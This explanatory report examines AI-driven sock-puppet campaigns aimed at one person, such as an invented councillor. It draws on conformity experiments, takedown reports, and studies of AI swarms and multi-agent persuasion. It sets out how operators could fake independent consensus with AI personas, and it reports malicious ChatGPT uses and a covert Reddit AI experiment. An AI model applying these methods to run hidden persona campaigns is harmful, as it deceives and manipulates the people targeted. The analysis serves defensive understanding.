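# The cost and effectiveness of AI sock-puppet campaigns aimed at one person

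## What a sock-puppet campaign against one person is

A sock puppet is a fake account that its operator, the person or group running it, presents as an independent person. Operators used sock puppets long before generative AI, mostly in bulk, to make a product or a political view look more popular than it was. In a sock-puppet campaign against one person, the operator directs several fake accounts at a single target, so that one party's wishes look like the separate judgements of several people. A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, can write for all the accounts, keep each of them in character, and fit the text to facts about the target.

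In an invented example, one operator uses six fake accounts to persuade a small-town councillor to let a company reopen a quarry. She must vote in five weeks and leans against it. One account, posing as a retired teacher, thanks her under her post about road repairs and mentions that the quarry once paid for the school roof. A few days later another, posing as a young father, asks in the town's parents' group whether anyone has looked at the jobs figures. A third poses as a birdwatcher, who might have been expected to object, and writes that the old pit is poor habitat anyway. By the end of the month all six accounts have taken the same side, in different places and styles, without speaking to one another. The councillor has seen nothing she would call pressure, but she has the impression that the town is coming to support the reopening.

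Each account has a persona: an invented name, history and manner. Together the personas exploit social proof, the tendency to take what other people say or do as evidence of what is right. Psychologists distinguish two ways a group influences a person, and *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), a study of people who take advice from several AI systems at once, gives the usual definitions. Under informational influence, people assume that the others are more likely to be correct. The councillor yields to it if she thinks six residents know something about the quarry that she does not. This influence depends on the accounts seeming independent, since six people repeating one rumour provide little more evidence than one. Under normative influence, people go along with the group to win acceptance and avoid social penalties. The councillor yields to it if she dreads facing the residents at the next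 school fair. This works only if the target cares what these particular people think of her.

### Four aims

The quarry operator wants a vote. Other operators want other things, and each aim has its own test of success.

An operator who wants to change an opinion succeeds if the target ends up believing something she would not otherwise have believed. Nobody can observe this directly, so someone has to ask her, and she may not know what she would otherwise have believed.

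An action is easier to observe than a belief, because the target either votes, signs or resigns, or does not. A campaign can also get someone to act without changing their beliefs about the issue. *Phase-based Tactical Analysis of Online Operations* (Nimmo and Hutchins, 2023) describes operators who persuade the administrators of an online page or group to share their privileges, then use those privileges to remove the administrators. This does not depend on the administrators' views on any public question.

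When a campaign aims to take money, its success can be measured by the amount taken. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) divides scams into three stages: contacting the victim cold, stirring up emotion, and extracting money. Some scammers also surround the victim with apparent fellow investors. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) alert *Group Chats as a Gateway to Investment Scams* summarizes an SEC complaint alleging that members of investment chats posted screenshots of winning trades and praised the tips. The security company Check Point investigated a similar scheme from October 2025 and concluded that many chat "participants" were probably automated or centrally controlled, asking staged questions for the victim to see.

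The last aim is to wear someone down into silence. The campaign succeeds if the target posts less, closes an account or leaves public life. OpenAI found a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement who referred to more than a hundred tactics meant to "identify, pressure, disrupt, and silence" dissidents and critics. Such a campaign can work even if the target believes nothing the accounts write, and probably even if he knows they are fake. Reactance, the resistance that arises when a person feels pushed, could quickly ruin the quarry campaign, whereas a harasser wants the target to feel pushed. Evidence about one aim is therefore a poor guide to another. For example, the amount a fake investment club takes in doesn't indicate whether six accounts can change a councillor's mind about a quarry.

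### The chain an operator must complete

Whatever the aim, the operator has to get through a sequence of steps:

1. choose the target and learn enough about her to fit the approach;
2. keep a set of believable accounts alive;
3. put the accounts' messages in front of her;
4. have her believe them, or at least take them as coming from real people where the aim requires it;
5. get the vote, the payment, the silence or the change of mind.

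Analysts of online threats call such a sequence a kill chain, a term from computer security, on the idea that a defender who breaks any one link disrupts at least part of the operation. Nimmo and Hutchins count ten links, drawing on the kinds of abuse that Meta's threat investigators handle, though they say not every operator goes through all ten. Their order differs slightly from the one above in that they put acquiring and disguising accounts before gathering information, because an operator usually needs an account to look around on social media. In practice the first two steps overlap.

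A real operation can complete one step and stall at the next. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* describes users whose work matched the Chinese government's priorities. They asked ChatGPT for public information about the dissident Li Ying, then for short insults to direct at his team's account. ChatGPT refused to write the insults, but the operators could still write them themselves or use another model.

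Outsiders most often misread the third link, engagement. Nimmo and Hutchins define it as any attempt to interact with people outside the operation, whether or not anyone responds, and they separate posts made at random from replies, mentions and emails aimed at somebody. Bergh (2020), in *Understanding Influence Operations in Social Media*, objects to discussions that rest only on counts of tweets and interactions. This objection is stronger when there is a single target, because ten thousand views don't help the quarry operator if none of them is the councillor's.

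The chance of completing every step is the product of the chances at each step, given that the earlier steps succeeded. With invented figures, five steps at 80 per cent each give about 33 per cent. If the operator has only a 10 per cent chance of reaching the target, the campaign has at most a 10 per cent chance of success, even if every other step is certain to work. Better AI writing helps mainly with profiling, keeping personas consistent and being believed. It helps less when the target does not read messages from strangers. Multiplying the chances is a simplification, since an operator with six accounts can try again when one fails. But the attempts are not independent, because one exposed account may lead the target to look harder at the other five.

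### Exposure and acceptance

Political scientists reduce the middle of this chain to two steps, following John Zaller's work in 1992. A person must first receive a message and can only then accept it. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) argues that research on AI persuasion has looked almost entirely at acceptance. In a typical experiment, participants have agreed to take part and are shown the message, so exposure is guaranteed. Exposure is much harder to get outside the laboratory. When the same researchers advertised a political chatbot on Meta's platforms, fewer than one in a hundred of the people who saw the paid version of the advertisement exchanged even two messages with the chatbot.

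In a mass campaign, the operator can increase the rate of exposure by spending more. With one target, exposure depends on that person's habits. The councillor reads every comment from residents because it is her job, so six accounts can reach her whenever they comment. A chief executive whose staff filter her mail may be almost out of reach, however persuasive the accounts are.

### What an AI swarm adds

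*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) gives the fullest description of the technology. It defines a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents, meaning programs that pursue a goal over many steps by themselves, with five properties. The agents keep lasting identities and memories. They work towards shared objectives while varying their tone and content. They adapt in real time to engagement, platform signals and people's replies. They need little human supervision, and they can operate on several platforms.

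Platforms use the term coordinated inauthentic behaviour for groups of accounts that work together while hiding who runs them. Older groups of "copy-paste" bots relied on repetition, manual scheduling and rigid scripts, and investigators caught them because the accounts were too alike to be independent. Agents that each write differently, at different hours, are harder to catch this way. The Max Planck Society's *AI “swarms” could quietly threaten democracy*, a summary of the article, names the main danger as synthetic consensus, the illusion that everyone is saying the same thing.

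Schroeder and colleagues write mostly about whole populations, and some parts of their definition matter less when there is a single target. An operator who wants one vote doesn't need thousands of personas. Memory and adaptation still matter a lot, because the retired teacher's messages in the fourth week must be consistent with what the councillor read in the first, and any replies to the councillor must make sense. A patient person could run six such accounts by hand, but a swarm would let one operator target more people this way at once.

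The article's passage on harassment is the most relevant to campaigns against one person. Schroeder and colleagues expect swarms to direct tailored abuse at politicians, journalists, dissidents and whistleblowers, adjusting to each target's responses. They warn that a target may have withdrawn from public life before anyone establishes that the critics were machines. They base this on how swarms could work and did not measure the effect on any target. They call their pathways to harm "conditional claims", and *Science* published the article as a Policy Forum, a format for policy argument. They also propose defences, from detectors of coordination to stronger proof of identity.

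### How researchers measure an effect

To test whether a message changes minds, researchers randomly assign participants to a group that receives it or a control group that does not. They then ask both groups the same questions and measure the difference in their answers. Because the assignment is random, the two groups would on average have answered alike without the message. In their first experiment, Chen and colleagues had some participants talk with a chatbot that argued for letting undocumented immigrants pay the lower in-state tuition rate at public colleges. Others watched a video of a teacher making the case. The control group watched an unrelated video as a placebo.

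Participants then marked their agreement with three statements on a five-point scale. Researchers can report such answers as an average change in scale points or as a percentage-point effect. If 40 per cent of the control group agree and 50 per cent of the message group do, the effect is ten percentage points. A participant who moves from "strongly disagree" to "disagree" moves one scale point but doesn't change the share who agree. An average shift of 0.3 scale points could mean that thirty people in a hundred moved one point, or that ten moved three.

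How long an effect lasts is measured separately from its initial size. When Chen and colleagues asked their questions again five weeks later, an effect of about 13 percentage points on the tuition question had shrunk to about 5. How much this decline matters to an operator depends on how long the effect needs to last. The quarry campaign needs it to last only until the vote.

Some evaluations use people's ratings of how persuasive a message seems. Chen and colleagues reject this method because such ratings rarely track actual changes in attitude.

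### From an average to one person

An effect of ten percentage points does not mean that the operator has a 10 per cent chance with the councillor. A message can win some people over and put others off, and the experiment reveals only the balance:

effect = share won over − share put off

In the figures above, 40 per cent of participants agreed without the message and 50 per cent agreed with it. That ten-point difference could mean that the message won over 10 per cent of participants and repelled nobody, or, at the other extreme, that it won over 50 per cent and repelled 40 per cent. The experiment can't show which happened, because no participant is in both groups. So even for a participant drawn at random, the chance of being won over could be anywhere from 10 to 50 per cent.

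The councillor is also not chosen at random. If 40 people in a group of 100 already agree, 10 waver and 50 are firmly opposed, a message that wins over only the waverers again has an effect of ten points. Each waverer has a 100 per cent chance of changing sides and each firm opponent has none, so nobody has a 10 per cent chance.

A real target may be much less or much more persuadable than the average participant in an experiment. Officials know their subject, have taken public positions and have little time to study a stranger's argument, whereas Chen and colleagues told participants in their video group to pay close attention. When they asked twelve specialists how much of the video's effect would survive as an ordinary YouTube advertisement, the answers ranged from 1 to 60 per cent. However, an operator may pick a target because she is wavering, and can use six voices over a month, while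 the experimenters used one for a few minutes. In the second experiment by Chen and colleagues, participants who had opposed the advocated position beforehand moved about as much as the rest. This makes the results a little more applicable to a real target, but they are still an average over many opponents, none of whom had a vote on the matter.

### Five kinds of evidence

As of December 2026, no published controlled experiment appears to have tested a whole campaign of this sort, in which several hidden AI personas try to influence one chosen person over weeks. Any estimate has to rely on evidence about the parts of such a campaign.

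- Experiments on group pressure come closest in structure, since they set several voices against one person. For *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (2026), researchers put each participant in a chat with three AI agents and recorded opinion and confidence after every round. The pressure lasts for a session, on topics that the experimenters chose.
- Studies of AI persuasion and personalization, which means fitting a message to facts known or inferred about its reader, have the best measurements. Besides the work of Chen and colleagues they include a large study of chatbots and political opinion in *Science*, which the London School of Economics summarized in LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* (2025). Usually there is one voice, and exposure is guaranteed.
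- Documented cases, such as the investment chats, have the right shape and real stakes. They lack a control group, and they come to light mostly because somebody lost something. Attempts that a target ignored leave little trace.
- Takedown reports are public accounts by platforms and AI companies of networks they have removed. They show what operators tried, but seldom what it achieved. For one romance scam, OpenAI's main evidence of impact was what the scammers themselves had typed, which the company could not verify. Even for mass campaigns the effect remains in doubt, as DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, notes of AI-assisted foreign influence on public opinion.
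- Cost data lie furthest away. A price shows what an operator can afford to attempt, and it becomes a cost per success only when someone supplies the chance of success from elsewhere.

One study falls between these kinds. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) analyzes a discontinued field experiment on Reddit in which 34 covert AI accounts posted more than 1,500 comments over four months. The accounts inferred users' gender, age, ethnicity and politics from their posting histories and tailored replies to them without their consent. Much like a real campaign, the experiment was live, hidden and personal. But the paper analyzes the identities the accounts claimed and the rhetoric they used, and comments alone cannot show how much any reader's views changed compared with those of a similar reader who never encountered the accounts.

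## How agreement among several people moves one person

The oldest experiments that set several people against one asked them to compare the lengths of lines, not to give opinions. In the early 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch seated seven to nine male students in a classroom and showed them two cards, one with a single line and the other with three. Each student in turn called out which of the three lines matched the single one. The task was easy because the wrong lines were too long or too short by at least three quarters of an inch. Only one of the students was a real participant. The rest were confederates who had agreed on their answers with the experimenter, and on 12 of the 18 trials they all named the same wrong line. The participant sat near the end of the row and heard most of their answers before giving his own.

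*Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955) reports results for 123 participants who matched lines by length in a group of confederates, who had been told to give wrong answers on some trials. On those trials, the participants answered wrongly 36.8 per cent of the time. People who match the lines alone answer wrongly less than 1 per cent of the time.

People varied widely around that average. In his full report on the same students, published in 1956, Asch showed that 24 per cent never gave way, while a little over a quarter gave way on eight or more of the 12 trials. The median participant gave way three times. Each comparison came up once early in the session and once late, and most produced about as many errors the second time as the first. Participants who resisted at the start generally went on resisting. These results don't support the idea that an operator can wear anyone down through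 persistence, although eighteen trials in a classroom are a poor model of five weeks in a town.

Asch interviewed every participant afterwards and found that their answers did not always match what they believed. Some of those who yielded had decided that they were wrong and the others were right. Some did not want to spoil the experimenter's results, and some took the disagreement as a sign of a defect in themselves that they had to hide. Many suspected that the others were just following the first speaker, but still went along. Among those who held out, some trusted their eyes, while others came to believe that the majority was correct but dissented because they felt obliged to report what they saw.

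In the few sessions where the participant grew suspicious of the group, Asch stopped the experiment and excluded the result. The 37 per cent therefore applies to people who took the confederates for real students. These numbers are relevant to an operator only if the target believes the sock-puppet accounts belong to real people.

### What one dissenter does

In another version, one member of the group answered truthfully. Participants then made a quarter as many errors as they did against a unanimous group, which would put their error rate at about 9 per cent. They felt warmly towards this partner but denied that he had made them independent.

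A dissenter reduced the subject's errors even when the dissenter also chose a wrong line. Errors fell to 9 per cent when Asch told the dissenter to choose a line further off than the majority's choice. They fell by only about a third when the dissenter chose a line between the majority's and the correct one, and most of the remaining errors were small.

Losing a partner could undo the benefit. In one series, a truthful partner supported the participant for six trials, during which 18 of 27 participants made no errors. When the partner then joined the majority, participants began to yield about as often as people who had been alone from the start. Errors rose less when the partner instead left the room for an appointment with the dean.

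This is probably the most important result in the literature for the quarry campaign. The town has real opponents of the quarry, and the councillor hears from them. A single neighbour who posts an objection breaks the unanimity on which Asch's figure depends, and the operator can't stop him from posting. In the investment chats, an operator who controls nearly all the other members can make the group unanimous. A closed group therefore seems likely to exert much more pressure than the same number of accounts scattered through an open one, though nobody appears to have tested this with sock puppets. An ally may help less when people can't see the right answer for themselves, as Asch's participants could. But in *More Isn't Always Better*, where the advisers were AI systems and the questions were uncertain, a single dissent also reduced the pressure to conform.

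### Replications, money and politics

Students in the 1950s may have been unusually obedient. Bond and Smith (1996), in *Culture and Conformity*, pooled 133 experiments that used the line task, with 4,627 participants in 17 countries. Participants conformed on 29 per cent of critical trials on average, and the rate in individual experiments ranged from 0 to 60 per cent. In the experiments that followed Asch's procedure most closely, the average was 25 per cent. Conformity had declined in the United States since the 1950s, and was higher in countries where people tend to put the group's goals before their own.

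In the American experiments, participants conformed about as much to a majority of strangers as to one of friends, but less to an out-group, meaning people they did not see as their own kind. Bond and Smith suspect that the strangers were effective because participants saw them as fellow students. An operator can take advantage of this, because personas who are strangers to the target can claim to be her neighbours. Nearly all the participants were students, so the results provide little direct evidence about experienced officials.

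*The power of social influence* (Franzen and Mader, 2023) reports a replication of Asch's experiment with 210 people recruited on the campus of the University of Bern. Each sat in a room with five confederates. Unlike Asch, Franzen and Mader paid some participants for accuracy. Unpaid participants answered wrongly on 33 per cent of the critical trials, compared with 25 per cent for those who received one Swiss franc for every correct answer. A larger payment might have lowered the rate further.

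Paying people to be accurate does not always reduce conformity. Franzen and Mader describe an earlier experiment by Baron and colleagues in which participants identified men they had seen in pictures. A cash prize for accuracy cut conformity by about half when the task was easy but raised it when the task was hard. The experiment was small, but the result makes sense. Someone who badly wants the right answer and can't work it out alone, such as a councillor who takes her vote seriously but knows nothing about quarry drainage, has good reason to look at what others think.

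Franzen and Mader then asked the same participants five political questions, which they answered aloud with yes or no. The confederates all said yes in some sessions and all said no in others. When the confederates said yes to more power for trade unions, 72 per cent of participants also said yes, compared with 29 per cent when the confederates said no. The figures for giving the federal government more power were 27 and 3 per cent. The average gap across the five questions was 38 percentage points.

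This gap is easy to misread, because both sets of participants were under pressure. Suppose that a share *p* of people would say yes if left alone, and that a share *c* of those who disagree with a group give way to it, whichever side it takes. Then:

yes-answers when the group says yes = *p* + *c*(1 − *p*)

yes-answers when the group says no = *p* − *cp*

If group pressure is equally strong in both directions, the difference in agreement between people whose group agreed with a statement and people whose group disagreed is *c*, the share of would-be dissenters who give way. On this assumption, Franzen and Mader's results put *c* at 38 per cent, close to the figure for judging lines. The gain over leaving people alone is smaller, *c*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share who would have agreed anyway. That is 19 points if opinion was evenly split to begin with. Franzen and Mader had no group that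 answered without pressure, so they could not check the assumption.

Two smaller experiments they summarize did include such a comparison. In the 1950s, Crutchfield asked people whether a society may suspend free speech when it feels threatened. Of 40 who answered alone, 19 per cent agreed. Of 50 who saw that others agreed, 58 per cent did, although their answers were anonymous. Mallinson and Hatemi studied 58 people's opinions on a local political issue, which is closer to the quarry case. After a face-to-face discussion of 30 to 45 minutes, 38 per cent of participants had changed their opinion, compared with 8 per cent of those who only read information against their view.

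None of this shows that a group can move a settled political view. Franzen and Mader point out that their statements were moderate and that participants might rarely have thought about them. Few students have a position on the powers of the Swiss employers' association, and they lose nothing by agreeing with five strangers about it. The councillor does have a position on the quarry, and her voters will remember it. The political results are therefore better evidence that a group could sway her on the smaller questions behind her decision, such as whether the jobs figures are sound, than that it could change the decision itself.

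### What each extra voice adds

If agreement among several people exerts pressure, an operator will want to know how many people it takes. The best-known formula comes from the psychologist Bibb Latane. Latane and Wolf (1981), in *The Social Impact of Majorities and Minorities*, apply it to conformity:

*I* = *s* · *N*^*t*

Here *I* is the impact on the target and *N* is the number of people who agree with one another. The constant *s* is the impact of one such person in a given situation, which depends on that person's strength (status, power or ability) and immediacy (closeness in space or time). The exponent *t* is below 1, so each additional person adds less than the one before.

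With *t* = 0.5, impact grows as the square root of the number of voices, so four voices have twice the impact of one, and 16 have four times the impact. The sixteenth voice adds about 13% as much impact as the first. Because impact is also proportional to *s*, a crowd of people the target has no reason to respect may have less impact than two people she does have reason to respect.

Asch's own data fit this badly. The table sets his error rates beside the formula.

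| Unanimous opponents | Wrong answers in Asch's experiments | Impact by the formula with *t* = 0.5 (one voice = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 13.6% | 1.41 |
| 3 | 31.8% | 1.73 |
| 4 | 35.1% | 2.00 |
| 7 | 37.1% | 2.65 |
| 9 | 35.1% | 3.00 |
| 15 | 31.2% | 3.87 |

Latane and Wolf's formula predicts that the first opponent has the most influence, but a single opponent hardly moved Asch's participants, and the third added more influence than the first two together. The formula also predicts that influence more than doubles between three opponents and 15, but Asch's error rate did not rise at all. Asch concluded that people respond to the impression of a consensus, and that three people are enough to create it. Latane and Wolf consider the levelling-off a small problem, since their curve flattens too, and the weak effect of the first opponent a larger one. They suggest that the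 students trusted their eyes so much that it took two opponents just to bring them to the point of yielding.

The formula fits better when the evidence of people's own senses doesn't contradict the group. Latane and Davis took a questionnaire around the Ohio State University campus asking whether local newspapers were adequate, and 1,008 people signed under "Yes" or "No" on each of its four pages. Some pages already had 1, 2, 3, 6 or 12 signatures, all in one column. When there was one earlier signature, 20 per cent of those who would otherwise have signed on the other side switched to match it. Each additional signature increased the effect by less, and the best-fitting exponent was 0.38, which means six people have about twice the impact of one.

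This experiment resembles a page of online comments more than Asch's classroom does, because the earlier signers were present only as a list of names. But hardly anyone has strong feelings about the sports coverage in a local paper, so the result may not apply to opinions people care about more.

The two patterns may reflect the two ways in which a group influences a person. *Group Size and Conformity* (Bond, 2005) reports a similar proposal by Campbell and Fairey. If people treat others' answers as information, they learn most from the first answer, and later ones largely repeat it, as in the formula. If they fear standing out, the pressure begins only with the second and third opponents, because disagreement between two people is common. An operator whose target never meets the personas has to rely mainly on information, so the first pattern is more likely.

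Bond's own analysis of 125 line experiments gives little reason to trust the exact curve, because a straight line fitted about as well as any of the rival formulas for majorities of two or more. When participants answered publicly, extra people made only a small difference. In face-to-face groups, ten more opponents would add just over half a standard deviation, a measure of how much participants differ from one another. The experiments also covered a narrow range, since two thirds used four opponents or fewer and only Asch used more than nine.

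The research doesn't show whether an operator gains anything by going from six accounts to sixty. If Asch was right, there is no gain. If impact grows as the number of accounts raised to the power 0.38, sixty would have 2.4 times the impact of six, provided that the target read all sixty and didn't become suspicious of so many strangers with the same opinion.

### Saying and believing

Answers given aloud do not show whether a group has changed what people believe or only what they say. Deutsch and Gerard (1955) tried to separate the two in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* by varying who could see the participant. They ran the line task twice with each student, for 24 critical trials in all. Students in a room with three confederates made an average of 7.1 errors in the direction of the group. Others sat behind partitions and answered by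 pressing buttons, while lights on a panel showed what three other people had supposedly answered. They averaged 5.9 such errors.

Hiding people from one another therefore removed only about a sixth of the effect. Complete anonymity might have removed more, because some students behind the partitions did not realize that nobody could trace their answers to them. But a person alone with a panel of lights still gave in on about a quarter of the trials, and someone reading comments at home is in much the same situation.

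Two other changes had far larger effects. Deutsch and Gerard told some of the students behind partitions that they were a team, and that the most accurate teams would win theatre tickets. Errors rose to an average of 12.5 per student, more than half the trials, and nearly half of these students mentioned feeling obligated to the others. Paying individuals for accuracy made them more independent in Bern, but the shared prize in New York made students conform more. Scammers who run an investment "club" create the same kind of team.

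Students who wrote down an answer before seeing anyone else's made fewer errors, averaging below three even when they knew they would throw the sheet away. An official who has already told the local newspaper that she opposes the quarry resembles these students more than Asch's. The councillor in the example only leans against it, so she is more exposed to group pressure.

Later evidence on privacy is mixed. Bond and Smith expected people to conform less when the majority would not learn their answers, but found no significant difference. In a later analysis, Bond found effects of broadly similar size for public and private answers. But in four experiments where participants faced the majority and answered privately, they conformed less the larger the group was. Bond suggests suspicion or reactance as the cause. Four experiments are too few to rely on, but if the pattern is real, an operator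 who adds accounts could get the target to agree in public while turning them against the group's view in private.

Even a private answer is only indirect evidence of belief, since a person can follow the group as a sensible guess and drop the idea an hour later. Asch had the same doubt about earlier studies in which students shifted their ratings towards what they thought experts or majorities preferred. He wondered whether the students had changed their ratings without changing their opinions.

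### Why the voices must seem independent

People give less weight to opinions from others who seem connected to each other. Wilder (1977), in *Perception of Groups, Size of Opposition, and Social Influence*, showed participants other people's opinions on a legal case and varied how those people appeared to be grouped. Two separate pairs influenced participants more than one group of four. Bond notes that people Wilder introduced as a discussion group had less influence than the same number introduced as unconnected individuals, even though the group's members had formed their opinions before any discussion.

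Harkins and Petty (1981), in *Effects of Source Magnification of Cognitive Effort on Attitudes*, found that three speakers who each gave a different argument persuaded people more than either one speaker who gave all three arguments or three speakers who all gave the same one. Their explanation is that listeners pay fresh attention to each new speaker and so think harder about what is said, which makes good arguments more persuasive and bad ones less so. In *Information Utility and the Multiple Source Effect* (1987), they found that the advantage disappeared when listeners believed the speakers had worked together as a committee.

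The quarry operator fakes this effect by giving each persona its own argument. The effect also explains why exposing the link between the personas would damage the campaign more than exposing a weak argument. Once the councillor sees the accounts as one group, she has reason to count them as one voice or to disregard them.

People are much worse at noticing a hidden connection between sources than at allowing for one that somebody points out. In *The Illusion of Consensus*, Yousif and colleagues (2019) had participants read several reports that supported the same conclusion. In one version the reports relied on different original sources, and in the other they all relied on the same one. Participants were equally confident in the conclusion either way, even right after saying that agreement between independent sources deserves more trust.

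*Inferring the Popularity of an Opinion from Its Familiarity* (Weaver and colleagues, 2007) describes six experiments that compared an opinion expressed by several group members with one repeated by a single member. Repetition by one person made the opinion seem more widespread in the group, even when participants knew they had heard the same speaker each time. This is probably because a familiar opinion comes to mind easily, and people take that ease as a sign that many others hold it.

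Yousif and colleagues measured confidence in a claim that participants could not check, while Weaver and colleagues measured beliefs about what other people think. The councillor could be quite wrong about what the town thinks of the quarry without changing her own mind about it. Because she is elected, though, her impression of the town's opinion may be enough to influence her decision.

### False votes and fake comments

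Websites often show other people's opinions as a number. *Social Influence Bias* (Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, 2013) describes a five-month experiment on a social news site where users vote comments up or down. The researchers randomly gave some of about 101,000 new comments a single false vote when they were posted. A false upvote made the next reader 32 per cent more likely to vote the comment up and raised the comment's final score by 25 per cent on average. False downvotes had no lasting effect, because other readers corrected them.

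The experiment improves on laboratory studies because the users were going about their ordinary business and did not know that anyone was studying them. It shows that real people can amplify a single false signal. An operator with a single target could benefit if residents begin to like the birdwatcher's comment, because the councillor then sees real neighbours agreeing with a fake one. But the users were only voting on comments, which takes a second and commits them to nothing. Muchnik and colleagues did not measure whether anyone believed the comments more.

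The closest test of whether apparent agreement changes beliefs comes from research on astroturfing, the use of fake accounts to imitate grassroots support. *The Disconcerting Potential of Online Disinformation* (Zerback, Töpfl and Knöpfle, 2021) reports an experiment with 2,353 participants on three political issues. Some participants read pro-Russian comments that posed as the views of ordinary users. The comments shifted readers' opinions in the intended direction and made them less certain of those opinions. The uncertainty may be more useful to an operator, because groups sway people much more easily when they doubt their own judgement.

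Some participants first received an inoculation, a message that prepares people for manipulation before they encounter it. Zerback and colleagues tested three kinds, and only one reduced the effect of the comments. It rebutted in advance the specific arguments the comments used, but its protection had worn off by the later follow-up. More general messages gave no measurable protection. They conclude that such warnings should be specific to the issue and repeated.

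Specific warnings are easier to arrange for a single target than for the public in one way, because a colleague who knows the quarry file could go through the likely arguments with the councillor in an afternoon. They are harder in another, because the colleague would need to know that a campaign was coming, and which arguments it would use, before the retired teacher first thanked the councillor for the post about road repairs.

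## Whether a group of AI agents exerts the same pressure

Asch's participants believed the confederates were ordinary students, but researchers who place one person among several AI agents usually tell that person that the agents are AI. Most of these experiments therefore measure how much pressure people feel from agents they know aren't human.

### One, three or five agents

For *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (2025), Song, Tan and colleagues recruited about 93 people online to discuss by text whether to allow self-driving cars on public roads and whether violent video games make young people more violent. Each participant talked with one, three or five agents, which agreed with the participant on one question and disagreed on the other. Everyone saw the same arguments in the same order, whether from one agent or from several taking turns. The arguments were scripted, and OpenAI's GPT-4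 wrote only short replies to what the participant had said. The conditions therefore differed in the number of agents and how they behaved as a group, but barely in the arguments they made.

Participants answered five questions about each issue before and after the discussions, on a six-point scale with no neutral option. Song and colleagues counted a change as positive if it went towards the agents:

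opinion change = rating after − rating before, if the agents supported the statement

opinion change = rating before − rating after, if the agents opposed it

When the agents disagreed with participants, those who faced three agents moved an average of 0.51 points towards the agents' view. Those who faced one agent moved 0.16 points away from it, a change too small to distinguish from zero. Five agents did not change opinions significantly more than one did, but 20 per cent of participants with five agents said they had felt some pressure to agree, compared with 12 per cent of those with three and 3 per cent of those with one.

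Song and colleagues report no significant difference between three agents and five in how far opinions moved towards the agents. They suggest that three agents were enough to look like a consensus, while five provoked reactance, but they did not measure reactance. With about 30 people in each condition, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect of five agents, so it doesn't show that an operator should stop at three. When the agents agreed with the participant, opinions became more extreme by 0.25 points with one agent, 0.13 with three and 0.58 with five, an order that no obvious theory predicts.

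The effect of three agents is uncertain. They moved people 0.67 points further than one agent did, but a rough calculation from the published averages and spreads gives a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.2 to 1.1 points. The effect appeared on video games but not on self-driving cars. Participants gave their final answers at the end of a session lasting about 45 minutes, so the effect may not last until the next day, let alone five weeks. The people who met five agents happened to be about seven years younger on average than the rest. Younger people in that condition reported more pressure, so age may explain some of the pressure that seems to come from the number of agents.

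The agents also made their unity obvious. They praised one another's points, and the agent hosting the discussion remarked on their agreement, which made one participant feel like an outsider "for a split second". An operator can't easily create this kind of pressure and also make the accounts look independent. The quarry operator gives up the pressure by keeping the six accounts from speaking to one another, which should make their agreement more convincing as evidence because they look independent.

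### Agreement as evidence

Song and colleagues also asked participants what kind of influence they had felt. When the topic was video games, the average score for normative influence was 2.9 on a seven-point scale with one agent and 3.7 with five. Scores for informational influence did not differ significantly. Song and colleagues think people see several AI agents as one underlying system, so a second agent with the same opinion only repeats the first and does not confirm it. People who saw the agents in this experiment that way would have been right, because all the agents drew on one script.

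However, the questionnaire is a weak test of this idea. Its two items on informational influence asked whether the agents had influenced the participant's decision and whether they had persuaded the participant. Someone who heard a good argument from a single agent could say yes to both. Neither item asked whether the agents' agreement had made their view seem more likely to be true.

*More Isn't Always Better* reports evidence that people treat agreement among AI systems as a sign of accuracy, at least when a question has a right answer. Its 348 participants, recruited on a Japanese crowdsourcing site, read short profiles of real people. Depending on their group, they predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone on a speed date would want to meet their partner again. They gave an answer, read advice from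 one, three or five AI advisers, each right 70 per cent of the time, and then gave a final answer.

Adding advisers did not make participants significantly more likely to switch to the advisers' answer. On the income task, for example, participants who initially disagreed switched 54 per cent of the time with one adviser, 64 per cent with three and 60 per cent with five. The split of opinion among the advisers mattered far more. The table shows how often participants with five advisers switched to the answer most advisers preferred.

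| Split among the five advisers | Income | Reoffending | Dating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 88% | 67% | 65% |
| 4 to 1 | 74% | 38% | 42% |
| 3 to 2 | 30% | 21% | 28% |

A single dissenting adviser reduced switching by 29 percentage points on reoffending and 23 on dating. The smaller drop on income was not statistically significant.

Unanimous advisers could also talk people out of correct answers. On the income task with three advisers, participants who began with the right answer kept it 60 per cent of the time when two advisers were wrong and one dissented, but only 21 per cent of the time when all three were wrong. The same pattern was weaker on the other two tasks.

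These figures probably overstate the effect of agreement itself, because the researchers did not control when the advisers agreed. The advisers were separate statistical models, which tend to agree when a profile points clearly in one direction, so participants may have switched partly because the profile looked clearer on a second reading. A better test would show different people the same profile but vary how many advisers agreed. Participants also had good reason to trust these advisers when they agreed, because their unanimous answers were more accurate than the rest, whereas a single operator could make sock puppets agree on anything.

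Participants reported little pressure, with average ratings between 1.1 and 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 6, and several wrote that they followed the majority because it seemed more likely to be correct. The results may therefore differ from those of Song and colleagues because the questions were different. A person's income is a fact, so agreement about it can be evidence, whereas agreement about whether society should tolerate violent video games proves little because nobody can look up the answer. If so, agents that the councillor knows are AI would have more informational influence on how many jobs the councillor thinks the quarry would create than on whether the councillor thinks the town should want it.

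### A companion who gives way

In these experiments, every agent held its position from the start. An operator could also have one persona share the target's doubts and then give them up in front of her. Sasaki and Inaba (2025), in *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, tested a version of this with 480 people in Japan. An AI agent tried to persuade each participant to eat more regular or more balanced meals. In three of the four conditions, a second agent, Yuu, joined on the participant's side and raised objections. Yuu either accepted the advice in the third of five turns or resisted it to the end. Some participants first chatted with Yuu for five turns about another habit, such as sleep or exercise.

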